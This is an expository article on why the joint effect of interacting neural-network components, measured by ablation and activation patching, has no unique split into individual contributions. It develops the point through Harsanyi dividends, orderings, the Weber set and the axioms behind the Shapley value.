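# Why the joint effect of interacting network components has no unique division into individual contributions

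## What it means to divide an effect among components

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a trained neural network's behaviour by what its internal parts compute. Its basic experiment is to switch off one part, run the network again and measure how much the output changes. When researchers switch off several parts, first one at a time and then together, the separate changes often do not add up to the joint change. They would still like to assign each part a share of the joint change, but many different sets of shares fit the same measurements. Mathematicians and economists faced this problem decades earlier in cooperative game theory, which studies how players might divide what they earn by acting together, and much of the vocabulary comes from that field.

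### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and an embedding step turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). The vectors then pass through a series of blocks. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each block as an attention layer followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer. An attention layer contains several attention heads, which run in parallel and move information between token positions. An MLP layer transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last block, an unembedding step converts each vector into logits, one score for every possible next token, which determine the model's probabilities.

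The residual stream ties these parts together. It is a running total: every head and every MLP layer takes the stream as input and adds its own output back in, so that at any depth the stream equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. For one block, with x for the stream on entry and h₁, h₂, … for the heads,

z = x + h₁(x) + h₂(x) + …

x′ = z + MLP(z)

and x′ goes on to the next block. A component is any part of the network that a researcher can switch off or replace separately, usually an attention head or an MLP layer. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model on which much of this research still relies, has 144 heads.

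Although components add their outputs to the stream, their effects on the network's output need not add up, because later parts of the network respond to the sum nonlinearly. Attention heads use an exponential function to turn comparisons between positions into weights, MLP neurons can stay near zero until their input passes a certain level, and a normalisation step rescales the whole stream. One head's contribution may therefore matter only if another head has also added something. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that this kind of dependence vanishes if everything downstream is affine (a linear function plus a constant), which is not the case in a real transformer.

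### Ablation and activation patching

Researchers switch a component off by replacing its activation, the vector it produces on a given input, with another value called the baseline. Zero ablation uses a baseline of zeros, and mean ablation uses the component's average activation over a dataset. Activation patching uses the component's activation from a run of the same model on a different prompt.

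Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate the procedure with a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher first runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations. She then runs it on the Colosseum prompt, replaces the output of one component, such as an MLP layer, with the saved value, and checks how the logits for "Rome" and "Paris" change. Since the prompts differ only in the landmark, a shift towards "Paris" suggests that the component handles information about the landmark. Patching a component that registers only that the sentence is in English would make no difference, although zeroing it might wreck the output. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) also cites an argument that replacing activations with zeros or averages takes the model too far from activations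 that could actually occur.

Patching can go in two directions. The clean run is the network's ordinary computation on the prompt under study, and the baseline run (most papers call it the corrupted run) is its computation on the contrasting prompt. Noising starts from the clean run and replaces one component's activation with its baseline value. If the behaviour breaks, the component was necessary for it. Denoising starts from the baseline run and restores one component's activation to its clean value. If the behaviour returns, that component was sufficient for it. Heimersheim and Nanda call it an underrated point that these two tests are not mirror images, which follows from simple arithmetic.

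### Two components, four measurements

Suppose a researcher measures an output such as the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one. For any set S of components, the value function v(S) is that output when the components in S keep their clean activations and all the others have their baseline values. Game theorists use the same kind of function, with players in place of components and earnings in place of outputs.

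The marginal contribution of a component to a set is the change in v when the component joins that set. Two cases matter most in practice. The first-in effect is a component's marginal contribution when every other component is at baseline, which denoising aims to measure. The last-in effect is its marginal contribution when every other component is clean. This is the effect of ablating that component alone, which noising measures.

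Now take two components, A and B, with these four values:

v(none) = 0, v(A) = 2, v(B) = 1, v(A,B) = 6.

The total effect is 6. The first-in effects are 2 for A and 1 for B, which sum to 3, so half of the total is missing. The last-in effects are 6 − 1 = 5 for A and 6 − 2 = 4 for B, which sum to 9 and overshoot by half. Both errors have the same source. With both components present the output is 3 higher than their first-in effects would predict:

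v(A,B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(none) = 6 − 2 − 1 + 0 = 3.

This surplus is the interaction between A and B, and it exists only when both are present. First-in effects leave it out, and last-in effects count it twice, because removing either component eliminates it. Each component's last-in effect therefore equals its first-in effect plus the interaction. In the example, 5 = 2 + 3 and 4 = 1 + 3. Vaidvanathan and colleagues derive the same relation for patching experiments, with a single head in place of A and everything that bypasses it in place of B. The noising effect equals the denoising effect plus an interaction term, which they compute from four outputs with the formula above.

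An additive split gives each component one number as its share of the total effect. The split is complete (game theorists say "efficient") if the numbers sum to the total. In the example, neither the first-in nor the last-in effects are complete, and a complete split has to divide the interaction of 3 between A and B. If all of it goes to A, the shares are 5 and 1. If all of it goes to B, they are 2 and 4. Dividing it equally gives 3.5 and 2.5, and dividing it in proportion to the first-in effects gives 4 and 2. All of these splits agree with every measurement. No further ablation can decide between them, because two components that can each be clean or at baseline have only four joint states, and the researcher has already measured all four.

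A finer experiment, such as path patching, can still show how the two components work together. In path patching, a researcher changes only what one component passes to one other component. This would show, for instance, whether B takes in A's output or both feed a third component. Such a finding might give someone a reason to prefer one split, but the 3 would still require both A and B.

When a researcher noises an early head, the later heads usually keep computing on the altered stream, so their activations shift too. Two experiments that both seem to measure v(A) can therefore give different numbers. If A comes before B, restoring A in the baseline run lets B respond to A's clean output, whereas writing B's stored baseline value into the clean run does not. The values in a table like the one below thus depend on the protocol as well as on the network. Once a researcher has chosen a protocol,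 each set has one value and the arithmetic does not change.

### AND gates, OR gates and parts that simply add

AND and OR gates are extreme cases that show the difference between the two effects. An AND gate produces the output only if both components are present, and an OR gate produces it if at least one is present. The table compares these gates with the example above and a case without interaction.

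| Case | v(none) | v(A) | v(B) | v(A,B) | First-in effects (A, B) | Last-in effects (A, B) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 0 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 2, 1 | 5, 4 | 3 |
| AND gate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| OR gate | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | −1 |
| No interaction | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 0 |

In the AND gate, each component's first-in effect is zero and its last-in effect is the entire joint effect. In the OR gate these values are reversed, and the interaction is negative because the second component added contributes nothing.

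Heimersheim and Nanda give a hypothetical example of an AND circuit. A model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" because an early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a later neuron responds to the combination of the two words. Restoring the head's output alone has no effect if "Peace" is still missing. Backup heads resemble OR gates. They do little in the ordinary run but take over, at least in part, after a researcher ablates the heads that normally do the job. An experimenter who only noises single heads will underestimate both the main head and its backup.

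Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) turn this into a general claim about search methods in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*. Noising recovers every member of an AND gate but not of an OR gate, denoising does the reverse, and both recover the members of what they call an ADDER gate, where contributions sum. (They call a circuit complete if it includes all the paths that matter, which is different from the completeness defined above.) A figure caption in the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) reverses this pairing, matching noising with OR gates and denoising with AND gates, which contradicts the last-in and first-in columns of the table.

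In the bottom row of the table, the interaction is zero and the problem disappears. There, v(A,B) − v(B) equals v(A) − v(none), so A's last-in effect equals its first-in effect, and likewise for B. The two effects sum to the total. Completeness alone would still permit other splits, such as 3 and 0, but a score that must reflect a component's contribution in some actual setting can take only one value, because that contribution is the same in every setting. The same holds for any number of components whose marginal contributions never depend on which others are present.

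Whether two components interact also depends on the scale of the output. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, the right one starts 4 logits behind, and A and B each add 2 to its logit regardless of the other. A and B don't interact when the output is measured in logits, but the probability of the right answer rises from about 2% to 12% with either component and to 50% with both. In probability, each component therefore has a first-in effect of 10 points and a last-in effect of 38. This is one reason Heimersheim and Nanda trust logit differences most when metrics disagree.

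### Why researchers want one number per component

A researcher can report all four values for two components, but n components have 2ⁿ sets. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, that is about 2 × 10⁴³ sets. Each head has half that many marginal contributions, and the first-in and last-in effects are only two of them. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), a survey of methods that explain a model by withholding parts of its input, explains that nobody can take in the full value function, so these methods summarize it as a score for each part or a short list of the parts that matter.

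The most direct use of individual scores is to rank components. In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) scored the 256 experts of Mixtral 8x7B, a language model in which each of 32 layers has eight interchangeable sub-networks and a router that sends each token to some of them. Each expert's score was an average of its marginal contributions to the model's performance on arithmetic. They then removed experts and tested the model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems on which the intact model scored about 65%. Removing the 70 lowest-scoring experts reduced accuracy by 14%, about as much as removing a single high-scoring one, and without the top 40 the model solved nothing. The ranking is useful for making the model smaller, but it was less reliable for predicting the effect of removing several experts together. Removing the lowest-scoring expert slightly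 improved accuracy, but removing the lowest five reduced it by 4% on average. Redundancy among experts would produce such a pattern, although the scores came from plain arithmetic and the test used word problems, so the change of task may account for some of it.

Researchers also use single numbers to find circuits, the small subsets of a network that carry out a particular task. The procedure in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* starts at the output, overwrites the incoming connections to see which matter, and repeats the test on the components those connections come from. Suppose such a search reaches an OR gate and noises A first. The output does not change, so the search discards A and leaves it at baseline. When it then noises B, the output collapses, so it keeps B in the circuit. If it had started with B, it would have discarded B and kept A. Chen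 and colleagues attribute part of the variation between circuits from repeated searches to this dependence on the order of testing.

Some researchers need contributions that sum to the total effect because a later calculation depends on it. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026), for example, divides an attention head's importance among its query, key and value inputs. The query and key determine which positions the head attends to, and the value determines what it copies from them. The method treats each input as a player that can be clean or corrupted.

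How an effect is divided matters more when people use the scores to decide what to change in a model. Chen and colleagues describe a case in which a connection is needed for one task but must be removed for another. If the connection belongs to an OR gate in the first task, an engineer can remove it with little effect on that task, because the other branch is still enough to produce the output. She could not learn this from a single score for the connection. Vaidvanathan and colleagues object more broadly that nearly every study measures components one at a time and then uses the scores to select or ablate whole sets, even though single-component scores don't capture the further interactions within those sets.

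Researchers have responded to the surplus in four ways. Some choose one rule for dividing it, most often the Shapley value, on the ground that no other rule meets a short list of plausible conditions. Others report the whole surplus as a separate interaction term alongside the individual effects. A third group gives each component one number but states the baseline used, and interprets the number only as a comparison with that baseline. A fourth group treats the components' scores as coefficients of a fitted model and judges them by how well they predict the results of ablations.

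## How many splits are possible: Harsanyi dividends and orderings

Two components have one surplus to divide, but three have four: one for each pair and one for all three together. These surpluses overlap because the surplus for all three includes what each pair produces jointly. Before counting the ways to divide them, we need to measure each one without counting anything twice. The economist John Harsanyi introduced a method for this in 1959, using quantities he called dividends.

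### The dividend of a set

Music streaming gives a simple example of Harsanyi dividends. Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero (2023), in *Revenue sharing at music streaming platforms*, study how a service should divide subscription fees among artists. They define the value of a group of artists as the fees of users who played nobody outside the group. For artists A and B, v(A,B) is then the fees of users who played only A, only B, or both. Subtracting v(A) and v(B) leaves the fees of users who played both. This remainder is the pair's Harsanyi dividend, the part of v(A,B) not included in the value of either artist alone.

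The same subtraction defines the dividend d(S) of any set S. Game theorists require v(none) = 0, so with a network the researcher first subtracts the baseline output from every measurement. Then

d(S) = v(S) − the sum of d(T) over all smaller, nonempty sets T inside S.

For a single component this gives d(A) = v(A), its first-in effect. For a pair it gives v(A,B) − v(A) − v(B), the interaction of the previous section. For three components the researcher subtracts three single dividends and three pair dividends from v(A,B,C). If she writes each of those out in terms of v, she gets

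d(A,B,C) = v(A,B,C) − v(A,B) − v(A,C) − v(B,C) + v(A) + v(B) + v(C).

The signs alternate with the size of the set, and they do so for sets of any size:

d(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T), summed over all subsets T of S,

where |S| is the number of components in S.

The formula is correct if the dividends of all the subsets of S add up to v(S). In that sum, a measurement v(R) appears once for every set T that contains R and lies inside S, with a plus sign if T has an even number of members beyond R and a minus sign if it has an odd number. If R is smaller than S, some component of S is not in R. Each T without that component can be paired with the set that adds it, and the two have opposite signs. All the terms in v(R) therefore cancel, leaving only v(S). Recovering the separate terms from sums over subsets is called Möbius inversion.

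The recursion determines every dividend, so a value function has exactly one set of them. *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values* (Dehez, 2015) traces this fact to a 1953 result by the mathematician Lloyd Shapley. He showed that every value function can be written in exactly one way as a weighted sum of "unanimity games" (AND gates on any number of components), and the weights in that sum are the dividends.

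An OR gate, for example, has dividends of 1 for A, 1 for B and −1 for the pair. The −1 appears because dividends describe the OR gate as a weighted sum of AND gates, so it doesn't mean that the network itself contains an AND gate and subtracts its output.

### A case with a backup

Suppose A supplies a signal, C backs up A by supplying the same signal, and B can use the signal from either. The following values describe such a case.

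| Set | v | Dividend |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 2 |
| A, B | 5 | 3 |
| A, C | 2 | −2 |
| B, C | 5 | 3 |
| A, B, C | 5 | −3 |

The signal raises the output by 2, and B adds another 3 if it receives the signal. The dividend of A and C is −2 because a second copy of the signal adds nothing. The dividend of all three components is −3 because B's extra 3 is counted in both the dividend of A and B and that of B and C, but B adds it to the output only once. All seven dividends sum to 5, the total effect.

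The last-in effects of A, B and C are 0, 3 and 0, and their first-in effects are 2, 0 and 2, so neither set of effects sums to 5.

The measurements determine everything in the table, but they don't determine how to turn the seven dividends into three scores. For n components there are 2ⁿ − 1 dividends but only n scores. *Beyond Shapley Values* (Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier, 2025) compares choosing a split to choosing how to summarize, and describes two large families of complete splits, one built from dividends and the other from orderings.

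### Sharing out the dividends

The simplest way to get scores from dividends is to share each dividend among the members of its set. For every set S, the researcher picks a weight λᵢ(S) for each member i. The weights cannot be negative, they must sum to 1 within the set, and a component outside the set gets none. The score of component i is then

score(i) = Σ λᵢ(S) d(S), summed over all sets S that contain i.

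The Harsanyi set consists of all the splits that some choice of weights produces. Each split is complete, because the dividends sum to the total effect and each dividend is distributed in full. Harsanyi shared each dividend equally and showed that this gives the Shapley value. Equal sharing is one of infinitely many choices of weights, and the next section covers the axioms that single it out.

According to Dehez, Valeri Vasil'ev studied the Harsanyi set in Russian papers of 1975 and 1978, and Hammer, Peled and Sorensen arrived at it independently in 1977 using "selectors". A selector assigns each set's dividend entirely to one member of that set, and the selectope consists of all weighted averages of the resulting splits. Grabisch and Li (2011) state in *On the set of imputations induced by the k-additive core* that the selectope and the Harsanyi set are the same. For example, sharing a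 dividend 30 to 70 between two members is equivalent to averaging the splits that give it all to one or the other, with weights of 30% and 70%.

In the backup case, A's score always includes its own dividend of 2. It can also include any share, from none to all, of each joint dividend involving A: 3 with B, −2 with C and −3 with both. The score is highest, at 2 + 3 = 5, when it includes all of the 3 and none of the negative dividends. It is lowest, at 2 − 2 − 3 = −3, when it includes both negative dividends in full and the 3 goes to B. By the same reasoning, B's score can range from −3 to 6, although the total effect is only 5.

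These ranges are wide, but the measured dividends do limit the possible splits. For example, 100 for A, −95 for B and 0 for C is a complete split, but no sharing of the dividends can produce it. Grabisch and Li show that these limits disappear if the dividends can change. They replace v with simpler functions that have dividends only for single components and pairs, match v on the total and never fall below v on any set. Every complete split, including the one above, can be produced by sharing the dividends of one of these functions equally. The lower bound therefore does not constrain the scores at all, so a researcher who drops the higher-order dividends to simplify her accounts has to say how she chose the pairwise function that replaces v.

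### Adding one component at a time

Orderings give the other family of splits. All components start at baseline and are restored to their clean values one at a time, and each component's score is the change in the output when it is restored. The scores are complete because each step starts from the output of the previous one, so the intermediate values cancel in the sum and leave v(all) − v(none). Averaging the scores over several orderings, with any probabilities, preserves this total. The resulting splits form the Weber set, named after the game theorist Robert Weber, who defined these averages in 1988.

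The backup case has six orderings.

| Order of joining | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| C, A, B | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Average of all six | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 |

A's score now ranges from 0 to 5, compared with −3 to 5 under free sharing of the dividends, and B's ranges from 0 to 3, compared with −3 to 6. The last row is the Shapley value. Sharing the dividends equally gives the same values; for example, A receives 2 + 3/2 − 2/2 − 3/3 = 1.5.

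The ranges shrink because an ordering is a restrictive way of sharing dividends. When a component joins, the output changes by the sum of the dividends of the sets it completes, so each dividend goes to the last member of its set to join. *On Harsanyi Payoff Vectors and the Weber Set* (Derks, van der Laan and Vasil'ev, 2002) points out that every ordering is therefore a selector, which places the Weber set inside the Harsanyi set.

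Most selectors do not correspond to any ordering. With three components, there are 24 ways to give each shared dividend to one member (two choices for each of three pairs and three choices for the triple), but only six orderings. In *Values of Games for Information Decomposition*, Kroupa, Vannucci and Votroubek (2022) call a selector consistent if it corresponds to an ordering. A consistent selector that gives A the dividend of a set must also give A the dividend of every smaller set containing A, because a component that joins after B and C also joins after B. The split that gave A a score of −3 breaks this rule, because A took the dividend of all three components while B took the dividend of the pair A and B.

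A similar test applies to mixed weights. A component's chance of joining last cannot rise as the set grows, so if the weights come from orderings, its share of the dividend cannot rise either. Dehez reports that meeting this condition does not guarantee that the weights come from orderings, and that Vasil'ev found a stronger condition that does.

The difference matters in the backup case, where no component ever lowers the output by joining. A's marginal contribution is 2 when nothing else is present, 5 when only B is, and 0 whenever C is. An average over orderings is an average of these numbers, so it must lie between 0 and 5. A score of −3 doesn't correspond to anything A does in any setting. Theorems by Weber, which Kroupa and colleagues cite, imply that the only fixed sharing weights that never produce a negative score in such cases are those that come from orderings.

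If no dividend is negative, the two families coincide. Marginal contributions then never shrink as a set grows, a property that *Stability Bands for Feature Attribution* (2026) calls convexity. Dehez adds that both families then also equal the core, the set of complete splits in which every group receives at least what it produces on its own. No dividend is negative for streaming fees, because each dividend is a sum of money that users have paid. A split of these fees is in the core if each user's fee goes to artists whom that user played, in any proportions. Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero show that paying artists in proportion to their total streams, one of the two most common methods, can break this condition.

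Backup components rule out this agreement. In the example, a division in the core would have to give A and C at least 2 each, and A and B together at least 5, which leaves nothing for C. So the core is empty, and the Harsanyi set is strictly larger than the Weber set.

When components back each other up, the choice of split can matter as much as anything else in the analysis. Here, C's score ranges from zero to the entire effect depending on the order in which the components join. Il Idrissi and colleagues argue that completeness is the property that matters in a split, and that the choice of v is more important than the choice of how to divide it. They are right that no split can repair a badly chosen v, but C's score varies here even though v stays the same.

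### Does the order of layers settle the matter?

Unlike business partners, the components of a network have a natural order, from the first layer to the last. This may seem to justify adding the components only in that order and dropping the other orderings as artificial.

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, worked out a proposal of this kind for the input features of a model. They keep the average over orderings but let the user decide how much probability each ordering gets. With two features the scores are

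score(1) = w₁₂ [v(1) − v(none)] + w₂₁ [v(1,2) − v(2)]

score(2) = w₁₂ [v(1,2) − v(1)] + w₂₁ [v(2) − v(none)]

where w₁₂ is the probability that feature 1 joins first and w₂₁ = 1 − w₁₂. Equal probabilities give the Shapley value. If w₁₂ = 1, feature 1 gets its first-in effect and feature 2 its last-in effect, so the whole interaction goes to feature 2.

The argument for unequal probabilities concerns redundant features. If one feature fully determines another, the two carry the same information, and the Shapley value divides the credit equally between them. Someone who knows which is the cause may want to credit it alone. Frye and colleagues therefore suggest letting known causes join before their effects, which they call the distal approach. They trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and let age, sex, native country and race join before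 the other eight features, such as education and marital status. Sex had a fairly small Shapley value but the largest score under this ordering, because it predicts several of the features that joined later.

Frye and colleagues also describe the reverse, a proximate approach in which effects join before their causes, and they use a variant of it to test for discrimination. In two artificial sets of college admissions data, one fair and one unfair, women applied more often to the more competitive department. In the unfair set, men also benefited from referrals that the data did not record. The test lets department join before gender, so gender's score measures only what gender adds once the department is known. This score vanished for the fair set but not for the unfair one, whereas the ordinary Shapley value of gender was nonzero in both.

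So the same causal knowledge supported opposite orderings, and the choice between them depended on what the researchers wanted to find out. Layers can also be ordered in either direction. Suppose A, C and B of the backup case are in layers 1, 2 and 3. If they join from first layer to last, A gets 2, C gets 0 and B gets 3. If they join from last to first, A gets 0, C gets 5 and B gets 0. The forward order gives each dividend to the member of its set in the latest layer, and the backward order gives it to the member in the earliest. Both orderings respect the architecture, which determines which components can affect which others. But this is no reason to credit a joint effect to the last component involved rather than the first.

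Layer order is also a weak guide to causes. C may sit in a later layer than A but read nothing from it, with both responding to the same word in the prompt. C's position then doesn't show whether its work derives from A's, yet the forward ordering gives C a score of zero. Finding out whether C depends on A would take an experiment such as path patching. *shapr* (2025), which presents a software package for these methods, states that the user must specify the causal order. Frye and colleagues warn that a mistaken order would cancel the benefit of their approach. They were also considering causal order in the data, such as age preceding education. They distinguish this from work that treats the model's own computation as the causal process, and note that such work found ordinary Shapley values sufficient.

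If a researcher restores one component of a network and lets later components respond, her measurements already reflect some of the causal order. She has therefore accounted for the order of the layers before choosing any ordering for the scores.

The forward ordering has practical merits. The scores of the first k layers sum to the output with those layers clean and the rest at baseline, which the researcher can measure. Frye and colleagues tested the equivalent property on a network that classified one-second recordings of brain activity as seizure or not. They added the 178 time steps in chronological order, and the running total of the scores closely followed the accuracy of separate networks trained on only the first part of each recording. The scores fell about a hundredfold after the first 25 steps, while the Shapley values stayed within a factor of ten, because any part of the recording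 is about as informative as any other.

Forward scores also need far fewer measurements. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads. If layers join in order and the heads within a layer join in any order, every set that occurs consists of some complete early layers plus part of the next one. There are 49,141 of these, out of about 2 × 10⁴³ sets in all. Kroupa and colleagues study games restricted to sets of this kind, where a player can take part only if all its subordinates do. The saving comes from never testing a head in a later layer while one in an earlier layer is at baseline, but these are the tests that would reveal a backup in a later layer. A forward ordering is a sensible way to study how the output builds up through the layers, but it is no better justified than other orderings as a measure of how much each component matters.

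### Starting from the clean run

All the dividends so far measure what components add to the baseline run. A researcher who ablates components starts from the other end and measures what the output loses when she removes them. For a set S this loss is

w(S) = v(all) − v(all except S).

Game theorists call w the dual of v. It contains the same measurements and has the same total, but its dividends are different. In an AND gate, removing either A or B loses 1, and removing both also loses 1. The dividends of w are therefore 1, 1 and −1, whereas those of v were 0, 0 and 1, so the interaction changes from +1 to −1. In an OR gate, the interaction changes from −1 to +1, because removing only one component loses nothing and removing both loses 1.

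Both signs are correct. A researcher who starts from the baseline finds that the two parts of an AND gate achieve more together than separately, and she might call them synergistic. If she starts from the clean run instead, the damage from removing one part overlaps with the damage from removing the other, and she might call the same parts redundant. These words describe the network only if she also says where she started.

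For larger sets, more changes than the sign. The backup case looks like this from the two ends:

| Set | Dividend from the baseline | Loss when removed | Dividend from the clean run |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| A, C | −2 | 5 | 5 |
| B, C | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| A, B, C | −3 | 5 | −3 |

Measured from the clean run, the division has fewer terms. B contributes 3, A and C jointly contribute 5, and we subtract 3 because B's contribution is already lost once both signals are gone. The interaction between A and B, which was 3, is now 0.

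The clean-run dividend of a set S is the sum of the baseline dividends of S and all larger sets that contain it, with the sign reversed if S has an even number of members. For A and C this gives −(−2 − 3) = 5. This rule follows because an AND gate on a set T turns into an OR gate when the researcher counts losses, since removing any one member is enough to lose the output. The dividends of an OR gate are +1 for each single member, −1 for each pair, +1 for each triple and so on.

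Because the dividends differ, the splits that come from sharing them also differ. B's score can range from −3 to 6 with the baseline dividends, but only from 0 to 3 with the clean-run dividends.

Some researchers deliberately choose a division that gives no credit to an input the model ignores. Il Idrissi and colleagues describe one such method, proportional marginal effects, which divides the variance of a model's output by applying a proportional rule to the dual. In their example, a model adds two inputs and ignores a third that is correlated with the first. At a correlation of 0.8, the Shapley value credits the ignored input with 16% of the variance. Proportional marginal effects give it none, consistent with the fact that removing it loses nothing when the other inputs are known.

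Averages over orderings behave differently from shared dividends. Removing components from the clean run in the order A, B, C produces the same intermediate states as restoring them to the baseline run in the order C, B, A, so each component gets the same score. Switching from removal to restoration therefore reverses every ordering but doesn't change the Weber set. A researcher who favours one ordering has to say whether it is an order of removal or of restoration, because removing A first corresponds to restoring it last. If she gives all orderings the same probability, this choice doesn't affect the scores, which are 1.5, 2 and 1.5 in the backup case.

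## The case for the Shapley value

An average over orderings needs a probability for each ordering, and in 1953 Lloyd Shapley made them all equal. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes the resulting score as an unbiased measure of what a player can expect to add to a coalition formed at random. Many other averages are possible, but a theorem shows that Shapley's is the only rule for turning value functions into scores that meets four short conditions.

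### Four axioms

Casajus (2012), in *Topics in Cooperative Game Theory*, states the conditions, which game theorists call axioms. With components in place of players, they are:

- Completeness: the scores sum to the total effect.
- Symmetry: if two components make the same marginal contribution to every set that contains neither of them, they get the same score.
- Null player: if a component's marginal contribution to every set is zero, its score is zero.
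- Additivity: if v and w are two value functions for the same components, each component's score for v + w is its score for v plus its score for w.

Shapley himself used three axioms. According to the *Shapley value* entry in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, the first covered both completeness and null players by requiring that if the output depends only on the components in some set T, their scores sum to v(T).

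Additivity is useful in work on networks. A logit difference is one logit minus another, and a result for a dataset is usually an average over prompts. If scores are additive, a head's score for the logit difference is the difference between its scores for the two logits, and its score for the dataset is the average of its scores for the prompts.

### Why only one rule meets them

The proof starts from Shapley's way of writing any value function as a sum of unanimity games, with the dividends as weights:

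v = Σ d(T) u_T, summed over all nonempty sets T.

Here u_T is 1 for every set that contains all of T and 0 for every other set. The two-component example is 2u_A + u_B + 3u_AB.

A single term, d(T) u_T, is itself a value function. Adding a component outside T never changes the value, so the null player axiom gives that component a score of zero. The components inside T are interchangeable, because the value stays at zero until all of them are present. Symmetry therefore gives them equal scores, and completeness makes these scores sum to d(T). The only score the axioms allow for each member of T is d(T)/|T|.

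Additivity then extends the result to v. A component's score for v is the sum of its scores for the terms:

score(i) = Σ d(T)/|T|, summed over all sets T that contain i.

So at most one rule can meet all four axioms. Averaging each component's marginal contributions over all orderings gives a rule that does. In every ordering, the marginal contributions add up to the whole total, and a null player contributes zero. A component's marginal contribution to v + w is the sum of its contributions to v and to w. If two components are symmetric, swapping their places in every ordering turns one component's list of contributions into the other's, so their averages are equal.

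In the two-component example, A gets 2 + 3/2 = 3.5 and B gets 1 + 3/2 = 2.5. The backup case, in which A and C supply the same signal and B uses it, has six nonzero dividends, and the proof divides them like this:

| Set T | Dividend | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| A, B | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| A, C | −2 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| B, C | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
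| A, B, C | −3 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Total | 5 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 |

### What each axiom excludes

If we drop any one axiom, other rules become possible. For each axiom, the table below applies one such rule to the two-component example, with an idle component D added. The total is still 6.

| Axiom dropped | A rule that meets the other three | A | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Shapley value | 3.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
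| Completeness | First-in effects | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Null player | Equal shares for all components | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Symmetry | Each dividend shared by fixed weights, with A counting double | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Additivity | Equal shares for all components except null players | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The last three rules come from Casajus. To show that completeness is needed, he uses a rule that gives every component zero, but first-in and last-in effects work equally well because both meet the other three axioms.

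Dropping symmetry also allows single orderings and the asymmetric Shapley values of Frye and colleagues. Fixed weights can give odd results when dividends are negative. If A has double weight in the backup case, its score falls from 1.5 to about 1.2, because A also receives a larger share of the negative dividends.

The rule in the bottom row shows why additivity matters. It gives A and B equal scores even when A adds 2 to the output, B adds 1, and they don't interact. Sharing the total in proportion to first-in effects avoids that, but it also breaks additivity because its weights change with the value function. It is also undefined for an AND gate, where both first-in effects are zero.

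### Doing without additivity

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, object to additivity in particular. They see little meaning in the sum of two games when the players are a model's input features, and they quote Osborne and Rubinstein's game theory textbook, which calls the axiom "not nearly so innocent as the other two". They concede that scores for a linear model would be useless without it, because a rule like the one in the bottom row gives the same score to every feature that matters.

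*Axiomatizing the Shapley Value without Linearity* (Young, 1982) had already replaced both additivity and the null player axiom with one condition. If a component's marginal contribution to every set is at least as large under v as under w, its score under v must be at least as large as its score under w. A component's score can therefore depend only on its own marginal contributions. The Shapley value is again the only method that satisfies this condition together with completeness and symmetry.

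The two-component example shows how the argument works without adding up scores from different games. For 3u_AB alone, symmetry and completeness give A and B 1.5 each. Adding 2u_A doesn't change any marginal contribution of B, so B keeps its 1.5, and completeness gives A the remaining 3.5 of a total of 5. If we add 1u_B to 3u_AB instead, A keeps its 1.5 and B gets 2.5 of a total of 4. In the full example, A must score 3.5, as it did without u_B, and B must score 2.5, as it did without u_A.

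Young's 1982 proof covers only games in which two separate groups never lose by joining, which excludes an OR gate. Casajus states Young's 1985 version without this restriction.

*Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) keeps the original axioms but requires them to hold only for games built by adding and subtracting subgames of the game under study. For a network, a subgame is the same experiment with some components kept at baseline throughout. A researcher who accepts the axioms for one network and one task therefore doesn't have to accept them for unrelated value functions.

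Other critics would keep additivity and give up the rest. In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) keep only linearity, which extends additivity to multiples of a function. They prove that if linear scores for input features are also complete and give zero to features without effect, then for a smooth model they equal the model's gradient times the distance from the baseline, plus a remainder. Under a further continuity condition, the remainder shrinks as the model gets closer to linear. They consider this too restrictive because gradient-type scores have known faults. But the remainder contains the interactions, so the axioms determine the scores closely only when there is little surplus to divide. The simplest version of their alternative gives each of two inputs a score by averaging the model's output over the other input, and these scores need not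 sum to the prediction.

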